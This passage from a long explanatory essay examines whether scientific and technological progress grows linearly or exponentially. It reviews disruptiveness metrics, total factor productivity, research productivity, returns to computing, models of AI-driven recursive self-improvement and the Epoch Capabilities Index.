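Even if average disruptiveness did fall, progress may not have slowed. The number of papers doubles about every 14 years. If the share of disruptive papers halved in the same time, their number would stay constant, and progress by that measure would be linear. The number of highly disruptive patents may even have grown. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found an increase since 1980, particularly in information technology.

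The data also have a serious problem. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a database lists no references for a paper, the paper gets a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. This happens because $B$ and $R$ are both zero, so the formula reduces to $F/F$. Papers with no listed references make up a larger share of the older records.

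A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the true average is 0.02 every year, but the share of papers with missing references falls from 30% to 5% as record-keeping improves. The measured average would fall from 0.31 to 0.07, a drop of more than three-quarters.

Park and colleagues had overlooked these entries because a bug in their plotting software left the highest scores off their charts. The bug hid 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents, between 4% and 5% of each collection. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially.

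Some papers cite nothing, so Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references and a score of 1. They found references in 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents.

Park and colleagues had run two checks that might have caught the problem. One adjusted for the number of references, but it assumed a smooth relationship, so it couldn't handle the jump at zero. When Holst and colleagues added a separate term for papers with zero references, the share of variation the model explained rose from 15% to 95%. The other check shuffled citations at random but kept each paper's number of references the same. Shuffling should destroy any real pattern of disruption, yet average disruption fell almost exactly as it had in the original data, because a paper with no recorded references still has none after shuffling.

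For papers, this is a strong reason to distrust the decline. It is a weaker reason for patents, where part of the decline remained. Park and colleagues also examined how varied and new scientists' and inventors' words were, on the theory that disruptive work brings new vocabulary. Missing references can't affect that evidence, but new words are a rather indirect sign of new discoveries.

### Total factor productivity

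Economists approach the question through total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. The standard formula is

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $L$ is hours worked, and $\alpha$, about 0.3, reflects how much capital contributes. Economists measure everything else and solve for $A$, which is TFP. It rises when people produce more with the same hours and capital.

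Textbook models assume that TFP grows by a constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that it grows by a constant amount. If US TFP in 1947 is 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 each year since. The table compares this with growth of 2.45% a year, which looks the same at the start:

| Years after 1947 | TFP, adding 0.0245 a year | Growth rate when adding | TFP, growing 2.45% a year |
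|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.45% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.64% | 1.62 |
| 40 | 1.98 | 1.24% | 2.63 |
| 60 | 2.47 | 0.99% | 4.27 |
| 80 | 2.96 | 0.83% | 6.93 |

If productivity rises by the same amount each year, its percentage growth rate halves in about 40 years. Philippon argues that US productivity growth has not slowed in absolute terms, and that economists, who have long puzzled over the slowdown in productivity growth, were wrong to expect a constant percentage rate.

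A straight line and an exponential curve fit the years from 1947 to 1983 about equally well, so a good fit is little evidence for either. Philippon therefore fitted each curve to those years only and used it to predict 1984 to 2019. The straight line came much closer, while the exponential overshot. He then made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 onwards, re-estimating the trend each year from the data up to that point. The linear forecasts were more accurate in every country, and the errors of the exponential ones were 30% to 60% larger. *Trends in productivity* (Jenner and Wheeler, 2023), a paper for the New South Wales Treasury, repeated the 1983 test on Australian data with similar results, although even the straight line overshot slightly.

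Productivity rises linearly over a lifetime but accelerates over four centuries. Philippon finds that its yearly increment jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and he associates the later jumps with industrialization and electrification. In the US, with TFP set at 1 in 1890, the increment more than tripled around 1933, from 0.017 to 0.057.

The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* accepts the linear pattern for recent decades but calls the model incomplete. Philippon suggests that a jump has a fixed 0.5% to 1% chance of happening each year, but in the very long run the economy has grown faster than exponentially, which would require jumps to become larger and more frequent. His estimates fit this pattern. The gaps between jumps are 180 and 100 years, and TFP grew at 0.35%, 0.82% and 3.26% a year just after each one, though three jumps are too few to forecast the next.

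*Report likelihood ratios*, an essay on LessWrong, raises a more technical objection by comparing how probable the data are under linear and exponential growth. For US data since 1954, the ratio is about 50 to 1 in favour of linear growth, but nearly all of that comes from the economy having become less volatile. If yearly ups and downs stay the same size in absolute terms, they shrink as a percentage of a growing total, so the linear model automatically predicts falling volatility. Once both models allow for this, the ratio drops to 1.56, which would move someone from 50% confidence in linear growth to only 61%. For British data since the 1200s, an exponential model with the same number of breaks did far better than the linear one, although, according to the essay, the fitting procedure may have failed.

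Philippon counts the falling volatility as a success for his linear model, but the match would be a coincidence if the economy became calmer because of something outside the model, such as better monetary policy.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that the essay asked for. It starts by giving the exponential model a 90% chance of being right, then updates each year on how well the exponential and linear models predicted total factor productivity ten years ahead. The US data are inconclusive until about 1960, but by 2022 the linear model has almost all the probability. The linear model also predicts better when the paper ignores volatility and scores only the central forecasts, which partly answers the objection. The result is the same for most of the 23 countries, and for South Korea and Taiwan, whose rapid growth might have looked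 exponential, but it is ambiguous for China.

They concede they can't rule out curves that bend upward more gently than an exponential. A revised version from July 2026, by Jones and colleagues, describes US growth as "conditionally additive", which seems to allow the increment to change. So the evidence against growth at a constant percentage is considerably stronger than the evidence for an exactly straight line.

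Whether technology appears to grow linearly also depends on the scale used. Economists can write the formula so that technology multiplies labour alone, which changes the technology term to $A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. If $A$ rises in a straight line, this version curves upward. Philippon prefers $A$ partly for practical reasons, and whether the other version looks linear depends on how one treats improvements in education. Output per hour also curves upward, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. So if TFP grows linearly, living standards can still rise by more each year, though at a falling percentage rate.

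TFP is also an imperfect measure of scientific output, because it includes gains from better schooling and better use of people's talents. Jenner and Wheeler cite an estimate that falling discrimination against women and African Americans accounted for 20% to 40% of US growth between 1960 and 2010.

TFP can grow linearly even while knowledge grows exponentially, if TFP rises with the logarithm of the number of ideas. In Jenner and Wheeler's example, increasing the stock of ideas from 10 to 40 raises TFP by only about 60%. Philippon describes one way this could happen, in which only the best idea matters and people try exponentially more ideas over time. If very good ideas are rare enough, the best one found so far improves by a constant amount in each period. This is close to Chollet's claim that exponential resources produce linear results, and it explains how Bloom and colleagues can find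 falling research productivity alongside steady additions to TFP.

Philippon argues that exponential growth requires a feedback loop, in which what a technology helps produce also helps improve the technology. A microscope may help chemists find molecules that improve people's health, but those molecules don't help make better microscopes. He thinks chipmaking comes closest to such a loop, with progress probably faster than linear but slower than exponential. In services he considers one "all but impossible short of a true AI revolution". His historical evidence is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI did create one.

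### Which measures look linear

Only the number of papers has clearly grown exponentially, and it mostly follows the number of scientists. Total factor productivity (TFP) offers the best support for linear progress, at least since about 1930. The importance of prizewinning discoveries has declined in physics, while in chemistry and medicine it rose and then levelled off. Incomplete records may explain most of the apparent decline in disruptiveness, at least for papers.

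These studies provide some of the data Chollet's critics wanted. They support his view that scientific results have lagged far behind resources. The number of scientists grew many times over in the twentieth century, but neither the Nobel survey nor TFP shows a rise anywhere near as large. His stronger claim, that science as a whole advances linearly, remains unproven. The Nobel survey comes closest to the measure he proposed, but it ranks discoveries without measuring how much they differ in importance, and it omits those that never won a prize. TFP can be measured in equal units, but it measures economic efficiency rather than scientific progress.

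The data also end too early to show much effect from AI. The Nobel survey stops in the 1980s, the citation data in 2010, the count of papers in 2018 and the latest TFP series in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

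## How much progress each unit of research and computing buys

In the long-run records, scientific results have grown far more slowly than the resources spent on them. Economists measure this gap by calculating *research productivity*, the progress that each unit of research effort yields. It matters for AI because companies can now expand their research effort by running more AI models. Better AI could speed up the research that improves AI if research productivity falls slowly, but if it falls quickly, the extra effort only keeps progress going at its old pace.

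### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide the percentage growth of a technology by the number of researchers working on it:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{(dA/dt)/A}{S}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology and $S$ is research effort, estimated as spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the wages of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

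Computer chips are their best-known case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 35% a year. That rate held steady from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, so the growth rate per researcher fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues put the industry's increase in research effort between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how much of the firms' research they count.

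In the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while the growth rate of total factor productivity fell. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the same growth rate. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity declined for most crops and for more than 85% of the companies in their sample. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then dropped from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006.

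These declines are for percentage growth, and Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For chips, research productivity rises if progress is measured in absolute gains. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. Measured by transistors added per year, each researcher in 2014 achieved over 150,000 times as much as one in 1971. The choice of measure makes less difference for the whole economy. Philippon found that US TFP has risen by about the same amount each year since the 1930s. If progress means those yearly additions, research productivity fell about 23-fold instead of 41-fold.

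Bloom and colleagues also estimate how much harder research gets with each improvement. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7% a year, so each 1% improvement in chips lowered research productivity by about 0.2%. For the whole economy, each 1% improvement in total factor productivity lowered research productivity by 3.4%. Each improvement thus made further research harder by less in chips than in the whole economy, but chips improved so much that their research productivity still fell quickly.

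### Exponentially more computing for linear gains

Computing power is easier to count than research effort. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared it with performance in five fields:

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
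| Weather | Accuracy of three-day forecasts | One-third of a degree |
| Protein folding | Match to the real molecule, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that succeed | 43 percentage points |

In each field, performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time computing grew by the same factor. Between 1957 and 2019, the computing used by chess programs grew by a factor of about 100 million, while their Elo ratings, the scores that rank players, rose about 38 points a year.

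The way chess programs search explains why. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, a program looking four moves ahead has 10,000 sequences to consider, and one looking six moves ahead has a million. Each extra move requires ten times as much computing. So when computing power grows exponentially, the number of moves a program can look ahead grows at a steady rate.

Differences in computing power account for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance across the five fields. These figures probably overstate the effect of computing, because algorithms improved over the same decades and it is hard to separate the effects of two things that rise together statistically. In chess, for instance, modern programs play far better than old ones on the same hardware.

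Whether progress looks linear also depends on the units. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produced exponential growth in those odds. The success rate of oil wells and the protein score can't grow exponentially for long, because they can't exceed 100. The study shows convincingly that a tenfold increase in computing power produces much less than a tenfold improvement on the measures people in these fields use.

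Such gains can still be worth a lot. Thompson and colleagues cite a cost of $4.9 million to $8.3 million to drill an onshore well. At those prices, a company that drills 100 wells and raises its success rate by 43 percentage points avoids spending about $210 million to $360 million on failed wells. They also cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy. But if computing stops getting cheaper, every further step will cost ten times as much, and they expect progress in many fields to slow for that reason.

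### When feedback produces acceleration

Economists often describe research with an equation that has room for both rising difficulty and rising effort:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,S^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

The constant $c$ sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) describes the effect of adding researchers. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\phi$ (phi) describes the effect of past discoveries. It is positive if they help researchers make new ones, as better microscopes do, and negative if they mostly use up the easy ones.

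If research effort $S$ stays constant, technology grows linearly when $\phi = 0$, exponentially when $\phi = 1$, and hyperbolically when $\phi > 1$. When $\phi$ is between 0 and 1, each year adds more than the last, but each doubling takes longer.

Now suppose research effort grows exponentially at a rate $g_S$, as it did for most of the twentieth century. As long as $\phi$ is below 1, technology settles into exponential growth too, at the rate

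$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\,g_S$$

So exponentially growing effort produces linear progress only if difficulty rises more steeply than this, or if output is measured on a logarithmic scale, such as an Elo rating. Chollet suggests a steeper rise, in which every discovery multiplies the effort the next one needs.

The equation behaves differently once AI does the research. If $S$ grows in proportion to $A$, then

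$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda+\phi}$$

and growth is faster than exponential whenever $\lambda + \phi$ exceeds 1. Take one field with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.2$, which add up to 0.7, and another with $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\phi = 0.4$, which add up to 1.2. Suppose technology takes 12 months to double for the first time in both. The table gives the length of each doubling in months, with a fixed human staff and with AI researchers whose effort grows in step with the technology:

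| Doubling | Sum 0.7, fixed staff | Sum 0.7, AI researchers | Sum 1.2, fixed staff | Sum 1.2, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 21 | 15 | 18 | 10 |
| Third | 36 | 18 | 28 | 9 |
| Fourth | 63 | 22 | 42 | 8 |
| Fifth | 110 | 28 | 63 | 7 |

With a fixed staff, progress slows in both fields, so measured research productivity would fall in both. With AI researchers, progress still slows when the exponents sum to 0.7, though less sharply. When they sum to 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, though real limits would prevent that. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't by itself rule out acceleration, which depends on how fast they get harder compared with how fast AI adds research effort.

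### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad drew on Bloom and Thompson in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. According to Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper, Thorstad argues that AI research will run short of easy discoveries, as chip research did, and that the slowest component of the process will limit the rest. He adds that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but the intelligence of computers did not grow by the same factor.

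That comparison is weak evidence because intelligence has no natural unit, but the underlying objection is stronger. Feedback makes growth faster than exponential only if research effort keeps up with technology, and Thompson's results suggest that it might not. If AI models' research ability rose only with the logarithm of computing power or efficiency, $S$ would fall increasingly behind $A$, and growth would stay below exponential for any $\phi$ less than 1.

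One reply is that a small gain on a test can be a large gain in value, as with the oil wells. A somewhat better AI researcher might choose much better experiments. Another reply is that the number of AI researchers can grow even if they don't get cleverer. If a software improvement halves the computing each one needs, the same hardware can run twice as many. Their number rises in direct proportion to efficiency, but their combined output may not, since that depends on $\lambda$.

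Bloom's own figures also give different results for chips and for the whole economy. They assume that $\lambda$ is 1. For chips, $\phi$ is 0.8 and the sum is 1.8, so chip research would accelerate dramatically if research effort grew in proportion to chip density. For the whole economy, $\phi$ is −2.4 and the sum is far below 1. Thorstad is right, though, to use the chip data against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had claimed that roughly constant design effort produced the steady doubling of computing capacity, because effort rose 18-fold.

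In the discussion below Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can replace people in most economically useful tasks and people can spend the resulting income on more AI workers. Thorstad replied that diminishing returns were one of his five reasons for doubt and that he had never treated them as decisive. He asked for a strong argument on the other side. He also distinguished accelerated growth, a jump to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, in which the rate keeps rising. If a company starts improving its models twice as fast, its growth has accelerated, but the rate may or may not keep rising.

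### Estimates for AI software

Thorstad's demand for evidence was reasonable, and economists have since tried to estimate the relevant numbers for AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a future in which AI systems can do all AI research but the amount of hardware stays fixed. It asks how many times software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. In the growth equation, this return is $\lambda/(1-\phi)$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $\lambda + \phi$ does. Forethought collected these estimates, most of them by Epoch AI:

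| Field | Software doublings per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but they are rough. For image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant field in the table, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers, which doesn't reflect changes in their ability. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing efficiency growth of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought itself advises particular caution with that figure.

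Forethought then adjusted the estimates by judgement. It raised them by up to a factor of two for improvements that people make after a model's main training, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. But all the past progress happened while computing power was growing, and some of it may have depended on bigger experiments, so Forethought lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. These adjustments are as large as the differences they are meant to resolve, so the estimates don't show whether software research would speed up or fade.

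Progress could be rapid for a year even if the return were below 1. If the first doubling took a month and the return were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and all five would add up to a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year. With a return of 3, those four doublings would take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop the assumption that AI already does all the research. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if human labour and computing power stopped growing. It would if

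$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\;\cdot\;\varepsilon_{R,C}\;\cdot\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is again the return to research, which they set at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms, the number of researchers and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year. The last term is the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities, which they put at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 15 points for a tenfold gain. Here too, exponential input produces linear output, at least on the ECI's scale.

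The middle term is the gain in research effort from one extra ECI point. It has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to speed up on its own. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, a little over half the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

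The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up the experiments they are waiting for. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Gains of that size would put the effect at about 2% to 4% per point, so the feedback would need to be about four to seven times stronger. Naam's estimate of five to ten times is close to that.

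Other reasonable assumptions push the result in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold drops to 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the last 8 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each would have been worth about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

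So the calculation is useful mainly for identifying what companies should measure. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

The speed of progress also can't show whether AI self-improvement compounds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. If the feedback is strong enough to outweigh the difficulty, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next; otherwise they fade. Progress can be very fast below this threshold if spending is rising quickly, and feedback can cross it before anyone notices an acceleration.

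### Bottlenecks

All these estimates assume that extra research effort keeps producing results. The most obvious obstacle is the computing needed for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work outside its final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI researchers have many more ideas but no more chips, most of those ideas will have to wait to be tested.

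*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing. The 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls these findings inconclusive. Forethought suggests some ways around a shortage of computing. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, and researchers can often predict a large model's behaviour from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing.

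But small experiments may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited very large models. If so, better algorithms would need more computing to be of much use, and progress in software alone would eventually stall.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total computing falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes less than twice as efficient overall. Improving the same process further saves almost no computing until the other one improves too. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

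In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI eventually makes AI research at least 100 times as fast. Lambert argues that automation suits problems with a clear numerical target, such as making a program run faster, but that these aren't the main thing holding research back. Researchers spend much of their time looking through data and following hunches. When Lambert's team was training a model called Tülu 3, for example, they found that a small set of examples about following instructions also improved its mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score.

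A commenter who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely replied that *AI 2027* already allows for this. In the scenario, automating all the programming speeds up research only about fivefold, and the commenter would guess threefold. The larger gains come later, from AI systems that outperform people at every part of AI research, including the messy parts. Lambert and the commenter agree that automating programming alone isn't enough, but they disagree about how long AI will take to learn the rest of the work. Lambert's examples can't show that AI will never learn it.

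Lambert also doubted that companies would give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of computing. That prediction looks weaker now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though that share may have been very small to begin with.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives a more precise account of why AI research might run into diminishing returns. It compares an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly picks everything within reach and then stops being useful, while people with ladders carry on more slowly towards the top of the tree. A second robot of the same height adds little. In the growth equation, this means a low $\lambda$ for copies of the same AI model, which weakens the argument that running more copies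 can accelerate research.

Their examples include a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human idea, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, while two improvements by AI systems saved only about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in spring 2026 that AI agents could match about a month of professional work on such problems before getting stuck.

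Each new AI model is like a taller robot that can reach new apples, so it should bring another burst of progress. If companies release models often enough, the bursts will blend into a smooth trend. Progress can therefore still accelerate under the picking model, but this depends on how quickly AI models improve, not on how many copies a company can run. The picking model stops applying if AI learns to do everything that human researchers do.

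### The falling cost of a fixed score

The cost of running AI models has fallen much faster than most other costs. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reaching a given benchmark score was becoming about 13 times cheaper each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had estimated 5 to 10 times. Rates differ widely between tests. Earlier work cited in *The Price of Progress* found a 24.5-fold yearly fall for one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, but only about a threefold fall for another, AIME 2024.

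A 13-fold fall each year halves the cost about every three months, so work that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. This is exponential progress on a scale with a true zero, but the rate is steady, not accelerating. The trend reflects better software, cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so it overstates the gains from algorithms alone.

It measures the cost of repeating something AI can already do. Lambert regards such price falls as ordinary engineering, in which companies get very efficient at tasks they know how to do. Garicano and Imas found that the next improvement at the frontier has become more expensive even as these prices have fallen. For AI research, the falling cost means that a fixed budget buys 13 times as many copies of last year's AI researcher. If Cunningham and Shetty are right that the easy discoveries get made first, most of those copies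 will find few easy ones left.

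## Combined benchmark scores since 2022

Measuring how fast the best models are improving requires comparing models from different years, but most benchmarks saturate too soon to allow this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes the comparison possible by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The best scores on that scale have risen faster since 2024.

### How the index joins benchmarks

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use *item response theory* to compare students who took different exams. The theory predicts a student's chance of answering a question correctly from the student's ability, the question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treated each AI model as a student and each benchmark as a single question with a percentage score:

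$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates models. A model scores 50% when $C$ equals $D$.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write code to classify data, with ARC-AGI, Chollet's original set of visual puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

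| Model's ECI | Expected WeirdML score (slope 0.08) | Expected ARC-AGI score (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To turn a score back into an ECI, solve for $C$:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

A score of 59% on WeirdML implies an ECI of 150, while the same score on ARC-AGI implies only about 147. Two models that never took the same test can therefore be placed on the same scale. Benchmarks whose scores rise steeply with ability give more precise estimates, as long as the model's ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. Near the middle of the range, gaining five percentage points by luck would add 2.5 points to a model's estimated ECI on WeirdML, but only about 1 on ARC-AGI.

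Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best reproduce all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index gives the number of benchmarks as 41. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group switched in November 2026 to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

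The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any straight-line rise in the best scores over time would be a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is plainly untrue, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It worked fairly well, accounting for an average of about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models tended to do better. An independent rebuild of the index, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, rates each model on four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are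 trivial for people and hard for AI.

### What a straight line on the index means

According to the formula, each extra ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by $e^{\alpha}$. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the odds would grow about 19-fold a year on ARC-AGI and about threefold on WeirdML. Linear growth in the index therefore means exponential growth in the odds of success, at a different rate for each benchmark.

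Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores also correlated fairly closely with task length, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

A straight line doesn't establish that capability itself rises in equal steps. The spacing on the scale comes from the S-curve in the formula, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Other S-curves can fit the scores equally well but would space the models differently. Lewis thinks this would mostly affect small gaps between models and leave the overall picture much the same. But if every benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would establish only the order of the models.

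The index also doesn't measure useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from its office. Neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted one straight line to the best scores, with a slope of 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 points a year on the current one. Soon afterwards, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that two lines fit better than one.

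That analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record when they came out. Epoch AI then tried 5,000 possible breakpoint dates. For each date, it fitted two lines that met there, one before and one after, and it chose the date that gave the smallest squared errors.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
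| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 8, 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore used two standard measures that penalize extra parameters. One favored the broken line by 13.5 to 1 and the other by 5.7 to 1. When it repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the data, the broken line scored better in about 90% of them on the first measure and 80% on the second. The same method applied to METR's time horizon found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

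This is good evidence that a single straight line is wrong, but the estimate of the earlier rate is based on little data. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the break, and four of those came out before 2023, when few benchmark scores were available. GPT-3.5's ECI, for example, could be anywhere from 104 to 122.

Progress before the break was also uneven. The record rose from 109 to 126 between Google's GLaM in December 2021 and GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. It then rose by less than one point in the eleven months before Claude 3 Opus. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while no other model has led for much more than three months. The figure of 8 points a year is therefore an average of a fast rise and a near standstill. Part of the acceleration in 2024 may have been other companies catching up with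 GPT-4, which was unusually strong, and then passing it.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI hadn't compared its broken line with a smooth curve. Its April 2026 study did, using eight shapes:

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Different for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Line with up to one break | One or two joined lines | Changes once at most |
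| Line with a logarithmic term | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$ | Rises at a pace that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Epoch AI fitted the curves to the ECI, to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and to two indices it built for the study. One index combined several mathematics benchmarks by applying the item response formula to individual questions. The other used results from WeirdML V2, adjusted for lucky guesses and for tasks on which nobody could get full marks. Because the time horizon was on a log scale, an exponential curve fitted to it represents double exponential growth in task length.

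A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, compared the curve's predictions with later models' results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first forecasts used data up to June 2024. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff.

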